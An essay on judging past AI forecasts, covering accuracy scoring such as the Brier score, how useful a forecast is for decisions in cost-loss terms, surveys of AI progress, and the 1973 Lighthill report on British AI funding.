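# Grading past AI risk predictions by their usefulness for decisions

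## How predictions about AI have been graded for accuracy

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have made public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s. Some concern capabilities, such as the year in which a machine will translate as well as a bilingual person, and others concern harm. Over the past decade, several groups have graded old predictions, usually by whether they came true. Less attention has gone to whether a prediction helped the people who had it make better decisions.

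A forecast from the start of 2025 shows how a prediction can be poor on accuracy and still be useful for decisions. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked its readers how likely OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was to raise its own rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models from "medium" to "high" within the year. The median answer was 30%, according to a later analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation. OpenAI did raise the rating, so the forecast, which put the chance below 50%, was poor on accuracy. But 30% is a large chance of something that serious, and an official responsible for biological security who believed the forecast in January would have had good reason to start preparing.

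### Kinds of prediction

A forecast is a statement about the future that is specific enough to check later, ideally with a probability and a date. A warning is a prediction of harm intended to get someone to prevent it. Warnings are hard to score because when one works, the harm never happens and the warning looks like a false alarm.

A scenario forecast is a story, with dates, about one possible future that its writers consider likely or typical but not certain. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a well-known example, *AI 2027*, and accepted that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures". Every added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, so graders check its numbers one by one. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, compares OpenAI's actual annualised revenue of about $20 billion with the story's $18 billion.

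A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens or if someone adopts a policy. Graders can score it only if the condition is met. If a government rejects a policy, the forecast of its effects is void, and nobody learns whether it was accurate. This is a loss because anyone choosing between two policies wants a forecast for each but will see the outcome of only one.

### Resolution and scoring

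Before anyone can grade a forecast, someone has to resolve it, which means deciding what happened by a rule set beforehand. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, observe that a forecasting target usually has to be "well specified and unambiguously evaluable" to be worth much. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post from the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, shows how hard this can be. Its author predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, decided in the summer that the prediction had clearly failed, and then found on inspection that the case was ambiguous.

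For a question that has resolved, the usual grade is the Brier score. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is (p − y)², averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. For the 30% forecast about OpenAI's risk rating:

- the rating rose, so the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49
- had the rating stayed where it was, the score would be (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

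Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, which makes that figure a rough mark of knowing nothing.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to score best when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which a forecaster landed on the right side of 50%, lacks this property because someone who believes 51% loses nothing by saying 99%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept plain accuracy only as a sanity check. They recommend reporting the Brier score together with calibration and the logarithmic score, which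 is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident miss.

Calibration is a looser standard, which a forecaster meets if, for example, about 10% of the events they gave a 10% chance happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be no help to anyone. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of the 100 does, so the calibration is perfect. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of those five wins, so 20% of the events given a 10% chance happened. This forecaster's calibration is worse, although the forecast is plainly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly but by a tiny margin, at about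 0.0085 for the second forecaster and 0.0099 for the first.

The tiny margin points to a weakness of the Brier score that matters a good deal for predictions of catastrophe, which is that forecasters can gain very little on rare events. If events of some kind happen with frequency b, someone who always states b expects to score b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for a 5% event, and lower scores are better. Paleka and colleagues work through an example with fifty questions of each type. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and guesses on the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin tosses does better, averaging about 0.10. If the rare events are disasters, most people would still prefer the first forecaster.

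### The 2016 expert survey

In 2016 AI Impacts, a non-profit that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers when each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would become feasible. Respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

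Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the survey's median answers six and a half years later. Because the definition allows a lab up to a year to build the system, Levermore compared what labs had publicly done by February 2023 with the probabilities for five and a half years after the survey, using the lower probability where that date fell between two answers. For example, the median answers for transcribing speech as well as a human were 10% within five years and 50% within ten. Levermore used the 10% figure and judged that the task had been achieved, so the experts received a penalty of 0.81.

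By this count, the experts expected about nine milestones to be met, and ten were, though some of the verdicts are debatable and Levermore's 90% interval is seven to fifteen. Levermore gives the Brier score as 0.21 in one version of the post and 0.19 in another with the same date, without explaining the difference. Multiplying all the experts' timelines by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to between 0.26 and 0.29.

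Levermore calls this a fairly good job, which seems a little generous. Nine of the 32 milestones had been met, or 28%, and giving every milestone that same probability would have scored about 0.22. So the experts' score owed more to judging the overall pace than to knowing which tasks AI would master first, although rounding down did hurt their score somewhat, and a single random reshuffle of their dates scored much worse, at 0.31. Text and code milestones came earlier than the experts predicted, while games and robotics came later. Six tasks entered in the calculation at 10% had happened, including writing good Python code and answering open-ended questions. Of the seven entered at 50%, four had not: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, mastering Atari games after twenty minutes of training, and folding laundry.

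Whether researchers' predictions are graded right or wrong may also depend on how the question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Half of them named the year by which an event had a given chance of happening, and the other half named the chance that it would happen by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied 34 years. The combined estimate for all tasks was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about all occupations.

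### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey had 421 participants, mostly recruits from X and the publication's newsletter. They were not a cross-section of anything. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

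| Indicator | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software fixes) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
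| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises to medium | low | 60% likely | yes |
| OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating rises to high | medium | 30% likely | yes |
| OpenAI's model-autonomy rating rises to medium | low | 65% likely | yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion rating rises to high | medium | 40% likely | void: OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
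| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts look good, but the median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because two errors cancelled out. It pools responses from before and after OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. The early group's median was well below the eventual result, and the later group's was somewhat above it. Epoch AI suspects that respondents expected labs to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

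The forecasts were less accurate on effects outside the laboratory. On the three risk ratings that resolved, a very small sample, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Many respondents doubted that models would give meaningful help to non-experts trying to create a biological or chemical threat. Revenue surprised respondents most. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but even from the correct base of about $6.4 billion, the two- or threefold growth that many assumed would have produced at most about $19 billion, which was still too low. Participants could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. Only 58% of these ranges contained the answer for revenue, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

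These errors only partly match those in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in that tournament underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated economic indicators. By 2025, forecasters were underestimating economic indicators instead.

These results offer little guidance on whom to trust about the longer run. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted benchmark results about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* similarly reports that accuracy on short-range questions in a 2022 tournament had no correlation with views on existential risk.

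### Results from late 2026

The broadest recent comparison, by the writer Benjamin Todd, is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). It looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came somewhat closer, and company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other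 important open problems. Most forecasters were right, though, to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

Todd graded these forecasts in October, though many were for the end of 2026. Grading this early can exaggerate how often forecasters were too slow, because a forecast that events have already overtaken can be marked as too slow immediately, while one that will prove too fast can't be marked wrong until its deadline. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) documents the effect in a sample of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 of them (1.7%) had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future, but they visibly shifted the measured calibration. Todd's one candidate for over-optimism, a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading labs' revenue at the end of 2026, could not be confirmed as too high until then. The FrontierMath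 gap is far too wide for this bias to explain, but the claim that nearly everyone erred in the same direction is less secure.

### What the scorecards leave out

The choice of which predictions to grade can determine the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site, collects the "loudest" public claims, and by September 2026 only one of its five settled entries had come true. The misses overstated how much AI would do and how soon. A reader of that page would conclude that people overestimate AI, while a reader of Todd would conclude that people underestimate it, and both would be right about the sample they saw. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among its predictions from 2018 to 2024. Its editors point out that they could have scored better by predicting that nothing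 unusual would happen, but that such predictions would "say nothing".

Graders also tend to choose questions that are easy to resolve. Benchmarks come with a number and a date, so five of the eleven indicators in the 2025 survey were benchmark scores, and forecasters did best on those. Epoch AI thinks the shortage of good data on real-world effects partly explains why forecasters did worse on them. If so, grading only what is easy to measure will overstate forecasters' accuracy on the subjects where people most need help.

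Vague claims can't be scored for accuracy. In March 2025 Todd wrote that the next leap after 2026 "might take us into beyond-human-level problem solving". That was arguably a good call, at least for mathematics, but the word "might" meant it could hardly have been wrong, and no scoring rule applies to it because it gave no probability. Many of the best-known warnings about AI are worded this way.

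Neither Levermore nor Epoch AI asked whether the forecasts they graded had led to any hiring, funding, regulation or delay, and a Brier score does not measure this. Forecasting specialists have known about the gap for some time. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a small panel of specialists to rank the field's open questions, the panel placed how to make forecasts guide action among the highest priorities, along with how to validate forecasts that have only partly resolved.

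## How usefulness for decisions is measured

Most methods for measuring the usefulness of forecasts come from meteorologists, who began asking decades ago whether an accurate forecast is also useful. Usefulness is easier to measure for weather forecasts than for AI predictions, because a weather service issues thousands of similar forecasts and many of its users, such as fruit growers and airlines, can estimate what a mistake costs them.

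*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways for a forecast to be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believed. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happened, which the Brier score measures. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions. Murphy also wrote that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value". *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes this line to argue that weather forecasts exist only to help people make decisions.

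Outsiders can rarely check consistency. The meteorologists Brooks and Doswell (1996) could not assess it in their own evaluation of forecasts. Likewise, if the head of an AI company tells an interviewer that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, nobody else knows whether they use that figure in private. A proper scoring rule removes the reason to misreport only for people who care about their score, and someone trying to raise money or alarm a government may not care.

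Quality and value usually rise together, but not always. In *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, Doswell and Brooks imagine a weather service that is always wrong, forecasting rain before every dry day and sun before every wet one. Anyone who noticed the pattern could plan for the opposite and do very well. They admit that this example is contrived and give a more realistic one, in which a service measures its accuracy by the share of storms it forecast in advance. The service can raise that share simply by forecasting storms more often, but a user harmed by every false alarm will then get less value from the forecasts. Murphy likewise warned that value may not rise steadily with quality unless people measure quality in more than one way.

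### When a probability is high enough to act on

The simplest model of a decision under threat is the cost-loss model, which meteorologists have used since the 1920s. Someone can pay a cost C for a precaution. If they don't pay and the event happens, they suffer a loss L.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the rule for when to pay. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so at probability p it costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, or:

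p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the decision threshold. Suppose a company can spend $1 million (C) to fix a weakness in its software, and an attack through that weakness would cost it $20 million (L). The threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the chance of an attack is 6%, the company should pay for the fix, even though an attack probably won't come. If the fix instead costs $4 million, the threshold is 20%, and the company should accept the 6% risk.

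The 30% forecast about OpenAI's biological and chemical risk rating could therefore give officials a reason to prepare if preparing would cost less than 30% of the harm it would prevent.

The model assumes that the precaution works perfectly. If it prevents only a fraction r of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(rL), so a $1 million fix that halves the expected damage is worth buying only above 10%. Richardson points out that the model also assumes people can express the consequences as numbers and care only about their average expense over many occasions. Both assumptions are doubtful for a catastrophe, since nobody faces enough catastrophes for the losses to average out. To address this, Richardson replaces money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person deciding. A loss that would bankrupt the company then counts for more than its dollar amount, which lowers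 the threshold.

### A less accurate forecast can lead to a better decision

Suppose now that the true chance of an attack is 10%. Forecaster A tells the company 2% and forecaster B tells it 40%. Their expected Brier scores, from the formula (p − q)² + q(1 − q) with q as the true chance, are:

- for A, (0.02 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.096
- for B, (0.4 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.18

A is much the more accurate. But if the fix costs $1 million, a company that believes A will do nothing, because 2% is below its 5% threshold, and will lose $2 million on average. A company that believes B will buy the fix and lose only the $1 million it paid. At other prices the result is different:

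| Cost of the fix | Threshold | Average cost of following A | Average cost of following B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2m | 1% | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| $1m | 5% | $2m | $1m |
| $4m | 20% | $2m | $4m |
| $10m | 50% | $2m | $2m |

The ranking reverses when the fix costs $4 million, because B's listener pays $4 million to avoid an average loss of $2 million. The choice of forecaster makes no difference in the first and last rows.

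An error in a forecast harms a decision only if the forecast and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold. B's 40% was far too high, but at a threshold of 5% the error did no harm. Exaggerating still isn't a good policy, because a forecaster who said 10% would have led the company to the cheapest choice in all four rows, while B does so in only three. A also does so in three rows, but not the same three, so nobody can say whether A or B is more useful without knowing what the fix costs.

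### The Brier score as an average over decisions

The Brier score has a close connection to these decisions. To see it, divide every amount by L, so that the loss is 1 and the cost of acting is θ (theta), which is also the decision threshold. Then define regret as how much more a person paid than someone who knew the outcome in advance would have paid. A person who acts whenever the forecast p is above θ has a regret of:

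- θ if they acted and the event did not happen, because they wasted the cost of the precaution
- 1 − θ if they did not act and the event happened, because they lost 1 when paying θ would have saved it
- 0 otherwise

The Brier score is twice the average of this regret over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. If the event does not happen, only people with thresholds below p have any regret, and the average is the integral of θ from 0 to p, which is p²/2. If the event happens, only people with thresholds at or above p have any regret, and the average is the integral of 1 − θ from p to 1, which is (1 − p)²/2. Doubling these gives p² and (1 − p)², the Brier scores for the two outcomes.

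*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) gives this result as a special case of a more general one. Apart from some badly behaved exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of regret over thresholds, and the rules differ only in the weights. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the theorem to work from 1966 and credits Schervish with generalising it in 1989.

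Scoring for accuracy therefore already measures usefulness, but for an unspecified user. The Brier score measures average usefulness across a population in which every threshold is equally common and everyone has the same amount to lose. This explains the result for A and B, which lead to different actions only at thresholds between 2% and 40%. B's advice is better from 2% to 10%, and A's is better from 10% to 40%, a much wider range that also includes bigger mistakes. A is therefore more useful on average, although everyone with a threshold of 5% would do better with B.

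Real users don't have evenly spread thresholds. Richardson collects estimates from the few studies that have applied the model to actual businesses:

| Decision | Estimated threshold (C/L) |
|---|---|
| Drying raisins | 3% |
| Protecting orchards | 2–5% |
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 1–12% |
| Gritting roads in winter | 12.5% |

All of these lie in the bottom eighth of the range, which gets only an eighth of the weight in a Brier score. This weighting can make a large difference. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which happened about 2% of the time. Their Brier score was only 6% of the way from the score for always forecasting the base rate to a perfect score. But the users best placed to benefit got about 60% of the savings that perfect forecasts would have given them.

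Other scores suit users with different decision thresholds. The logarithmic score weights each threshold θ by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out, so a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as a 50% one. This narrows the gap between A and B. Compared with a forecaster who reported the true 10%, B's extra penalty is 14 times A's under the Brier score but less than three times A's under the logarithmic score.

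An evaluator who knows which thresholds matter can build a proper scoring rule around them, as *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains. Otherwise, the evaluator can plot each forecaster's average regret at every threshold in a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's line is lower everywhere, that forecaster scores better under every proper scoring rule, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes, and no user has a reason to choose the other. If the lines cross, as they would for A and B, the better forecaster depends on which thresholds matter to the user.

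The probability of harm needed to justify acting on an AI risk varies with the action. Hiring a few specialists in biological security costs little compared with a pandemic, so a small probability is enough to justify hiring them. Halting the development of a technology for years is very expensive, so someone who supports the hiring because of a forecast can still reasonably oppose a halt.

### What information is worth before it arrives

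The same arithmetic can show whether a forecast is worth commissioning. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Suppose the company again puts the chance of a $20 million attack at 10%, but the fix costs $3 million. The threshold for buying the fix is now 15%, so without further information the company does nothing and loses $2 million on average.

An auditor now offers to investigate. One time in five, the auditor's report would raise the chance of an attack to 40%. Otherwise it would lower the chance to 2.5%. (These average out to 10%, as they must if the company's starting estimate is sound.) The company would then act as follows:

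- after a high report, it would buy the fix for $3 million
- after a low report, it would do nothing and lose 2.5% of $20 million, or $0.5 million, on average

With the report, the company's average cost is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = $1 million, compared with $2 million without it, so the report is worth $1 million. With perfect information, the company would buy the fix only in the 10% of cases when an attack was coming. Its average cost would then be $0.3 million, so perfect information would be worth $1.7 million. Richardson uses the report's value as a percentage of the value of perfect information, here 59%, as the standard measure of a forecast's value.

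All of the gain comes from high reports, which occur one time in five. After a high report, doing nothing would cost $8 million on average and the fix costs $3 million, so the company gains $5 million on average by making the fix. A low report doesn't change the decision, because the company was going to do nothing anyway. The company can therefore be right to pay for a forecast that turns out not to affect its decision.

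If no possible report would change the decision, the value of information is zero. If the fix costs $9 million, the threshold is 45% and the company would not buy it even after a high report. If it costs $0.4 million, the threshold is 2% and the company would buy it after either report. The report is equally accurate in every case, but it is worth most, $1.2 million, when the fix costs $2 million and the threshold equals the company's starting estimate of 10%. Richardson gives the general result that forecasts are most valuable to users whose threshold equals the event's usual frequency, because without the forecast they would have no reason to prefer either choice. Forecasting researchers have used similar reasoning to choose which questions about AI to ask.

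A prediction's usefulness also depends on when it arrives. Millner and Heyen (2017) describe a relief organiser who receives a forecast on Sunday of where a hurricane will be on Friday. Better forecasts will follow during the week, but changing plans late is costly. The Sunday forecast's value depends on how quickly the forecasts improve and how much it costs to adjust. In the software example, if waiting for the auditor doubles the price of the fix to $6 million, the report's value falls to $0.4 million. If the price rises to $8 million, the report is worth nothing. A rough early warning can therefore be more useful than an accurate later one, which matters for any technology that is cheaper to regulate or redesign before people depend on it.

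### Seven questions about a past prediction

Nobody knows the true chance of most of the events that people have predicted about AI, and many of those events can happen only once. A grader can't compute an average over thousands of cases, as a weather service can. What a grader can do is look at the record of each prediction and ask:

1. What exactly did the forecaster or warner say, and with what probability and date?
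2. How accurate was it?
3. Who had the prediction when they had a decision to make?
4. What would they have done without it?
5. What did they do?
6. Was that reasonable, given what they could have known at the time?
7. What did it cost, including anything they gave up?

A prediction's usefulness for a decision depends on the difference between what people did and what they would have done without the prediction. If they would have done the same thing anyway, the prediction was of no use for that decision, however accurate it was. Usefulness can also be negative, when a prediction leads someone to abandon a better plan. Because readers have different thresholds for acting, the same prediction can help one and harm another.

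### Finding out what a prediction changed

The hardest thing to establish is usually what people would have done without the prediction. Doswell and Brooks found this hard even for weather, where they wanted to know what costs people would have borne with no forecast. They describe a cost-benefit study of the US National Weather Service based on a telephone survey of about 1,300 people, who were willing to pay an average of about $24 a year for weather services. They did not think it was good enough to ask people how much they valued forecasts. They preferred a study of a single airline at a single airport, whose author worked directly with the airline. The airline used forecasts to decide whether to load extra fuel in case a flight had to divert. Unneeded fuel adds weight and cost, while too little fuel means diverting when the weather is bad, so the author could put credible figures on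 both mistakes.

They also point out that a forecast of a large loss is not necessarily useful. Hail can destroy a farmer's crop, but warnings of severe thunderstorms generally come less than an hour ahead, too late for the farmer to do much to save it. Insurance would help, but the decision to buy it depends on how often hail falls in the area, not on tomorrow's forecast. Similarly, readers may be unable to act on a correct and alarming prediction that AI will cause a particular harm.

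Public decisions raise a further problem because there may be no single decision-maker. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to evaluators of government programmes, Weiss argued that their profession had imagined a "benevolent despot" who would read a study and carry out its findings. In practice, groups with different interests bargain over a policy, or it takes shape through small steps in many offices and looks like a decision only afterwards. The people taking those steps act on what they already know and seldom look for new information. Weiss reported that a single study rarely changes the programme it examines. But officials say that ideas from research influence them, and those ideas reach them through their staff, expert commissions, interest groups and the press. A newspaper story has particular force because each official knows all the others will have seen it.

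AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of a 1979 article by Weiss, lists seven accounts of what it means to use research. Most of them fit within a simpler division into three kinds of use, which applies equally well to predictions:

- instrumental use, when someone acts directly on a finding
- conceptual use, when a finding changes how people think about a problem, perhaps without leading to any particular decision
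- symbolic use, when people cite a finding to justify something they had already decided, or commission research to deflect criticism

The cost-loss model describes instrumental use, which is uncommon. According to AcaWiki, Weiss thought that instrumental use required an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". Among other things, a well-defined decision has to depend on information, and clear findings have to reach the right people while they are still deciding, without offending strong political interests. Conceptual use is probably more common. Conaway, who has worked on bringing research and policy closer together, quotes Weiss as observing that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems".

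A prediction shouldn't be dismissed just because no law or budget can be traced to it, since it may still have changed how people think. But this conceptual influence is easy to claim and hard to check, and it isn't always good. For example, a warning could get everyone talking about the wrong danger. According to AcaWiki, Weiss was concerned that false generalisations can spread in the same way as true ones, and that sensational work can crowd out important work.

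Symbolic use means citing a prediction to justify a decision already made. The prediction gets no credit for that decision, which would have been the same without it, but it may have influenced other people. For example, if a minister has already settled on a policy and cites a forecast to win over parliament, the forecast may change some votes.

### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

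Scholars of intelligence agencies have struggled with similar problems and have not agreed on a standard. One option is to judge analysts by whether they were accurate or prevented surprise, but this amounts to demanding perfection. A less strict version compares successes with failures, but nobody knows what the success rate is, or what it should be for questions this hard. Another option is to ask the officials who received the analysis whether it was relevant and useful. This comes closest to measuring usefulness for decisions, but officials may be most pleased with analysis that supports what they have already decided. Their testimony is worth having, especially if they gave it at the time, but it isn't enough to establish that the analysis was useful.

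Hindsight bias affects all of these judgments. Once people know what happened, they tend to believe it was more predictable than it was. After a disaster, earlier warnings about it look obviously right, and people forget the equally confident warnings about things that never happened. Precautions also look foolish when no disaster follows.

The software example shows that judging a decision by its outcome can be misleading. Suppose that ten companies each face a separate 10% chance of a $20 million attack, and each can prevent it for $1 million. Paying is the better policy, because it costs the ten companies $10 million in total, while not paying would lose them $20 million on average. Yet on average nine of the ten would not have been attacked, and an investigator who knew which ones and judged each company separately would conclude that those nine had wasted their money.

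The remedy is to judge a decision by the probabilities and stakes that its makers could reasonably have estimated at the time. Documents written before the outcome are better evidence of this than later interviews. It also helps to know what other informed people thought then, since a view that now looks absurd may have been common. The same standard applies when things turned out well. A company that bought the $4 million fix because B put the chance of an attack at 40% might feel vindicated when someone attempted one. If the evidence available when it bought the fix supported only 10%, the company still made a poor decision and was lucky.

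### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Intelligence agencies' successful warnings can also look like false alarms. A paper by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, quotes the objection that outsiders rarely know whether an analysis influenced policymakers, so they can't tell the two apart.

Ordinary scoring can give the better forecaster a worse score here. Suppose B's 40% was the correct probability of an attack if the company did nothing. The company believes B, buys the fix and suffers no attack. Because the company acted on B's forecast, B gets a Brier score of 0.16 for this event, while A, who said 2%, gets an almost perfect 0.0004.

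B could state the warning as a conditional forecast, such as a 40% chance of a successful attack if the company does not fix the weakness. B would then avoid a penalty if the company fixes it, but only warnings that people ignored would be scored. If people tend to heed the best-supported warnings, the scored ones will be weaker, and the people who gave them will look less reliable than they are.

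A grader can often do better by looking for evidence of what would have happened without the fix. If the company's records show that attackers tried to exploit the weakness after the fix and failed, the warning was sound. If the records would have captured such attempts but contain none, that counts against the warning. The grader can also look at what happened to other companies that had the same weakness and didn't fix it, provided they were equally attractive targets.

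Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can say the warning prevented the disaster, so the grader also has to check the timing and the mechanism. The claim is plausible only if the warning led someone to take a precaution that could have stopped the harm, and they took it before the harm was due. If the company ignored B and no attack came, B didn't prevent one.

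## The Lighthill report and British AI funding, 1973

In 1973 the Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities, published a survey of AI by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. He concluded that work on general-purpose machine intelligence had failed and would probably keep failing. The council had asked for the survey to help it choose which AI research to fund, and few predictions about AI have been tied so directly to a decision.

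### The forecasts Lighthill was answering

By 1972 the field had a record of confident forecasts. The best known came from two American pioneers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In a speech that Simon gave in 1957 and published with Newell in 1958, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem, according to *The Lighthill Report 1973*, an unsigned online history. Simon made broader claims in the 1960s, and the historian Thomas Haigh quotes one in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Lighthill quoted letters from "able and respected scientists" who were still making such forecasts in 1972.

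| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1957–58 | 1967–68 | missed |
| A computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1957–58 | 1967–68 | missed |
| Machines can replace people in every function of an organisation | 1960 | well before 1985 | missed |
| Machines can do any work a person can do | 1965 | 1985 | missed |
| An all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge is possible | 1972 | 1980s | missed |
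| Machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence | 1972 | 2000 | missed |

The chess forecast came true after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Scry AI, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution & 100 Years of AI (1950-2050)*). The theorem forecast also came true decades late. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

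These forecasts probably helped the people who made them more than the sponsors who funded the work. AI had few products to sell and only a handful of sponsors, so the field's health, as Haigh puts it, depended on persuading those sponsors that spectacular success was near. By 1972 the first deadlines had passed, and the forecasts had become evidence against the field.

### What the council asked for and what it got

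Applications for AI grants were increasing, and researchers at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had founded Britain's longest-established AI group, were pressing for an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, for an outsider's view. *What is science for?* (Agar 2020), a study based on Lighthill's papers, reports that he worked on it for 39 days and charged £491.40.

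The council published the survey together with four replies, now available online as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people at specific tasks such as reading print or translating
- B, "building robots", meaning machines and programs that imitate human abilities such as seeing, talking or solving puzzles, usually in a toy world of coloured blocks or a chessboard
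- C, computer models of the brain and nervous system, for use in biology and psychology

B also stood for "bridge", because Lighthill thought the main justification for this work was what it could contribute to the other two categories. Agar finds it ironic that Michie had drawn a similar map of the field, a dumbbell with its two bells joined by a bridge, in an earlier report to the council. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken the picture from that report, directly or indirectly.

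Lighthill judged that A and C deserved support and had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He thought B had not succeeded even by its own standards. His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program with ten options at each step has 100 possible sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten. Programs avoided this only when people built in extensive knowledge of one narrow subject. The best example was Dendral, which worked out chemical structures from laboratory data. Chess programs also relied on human knowledge, and had reached only the level of a county club player.

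Lighthill used this to forecast the next 25 years. He expected work in A and C to advance by moving closer to industry, biology and psychology. He expected B to keep disappointing people and to lose prestige and then money, until AI split up as a field. He also reported that those who had studied the work generally thought systems able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic before 2000. He considered anything beyond 2000 too uncertain to influence a research decision. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and he made no costed recommendations.

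### The replies

Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their opinions, although the survey listed several of them among its influences. Michie also thought "building robots" was the wrong name for the middle category, because a robot was test equipment, like a wind tunnel. He argued that the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds is the science of aerodynamics rather than wind tunnels, and he hoped to develop an equivalent science of intelligence.

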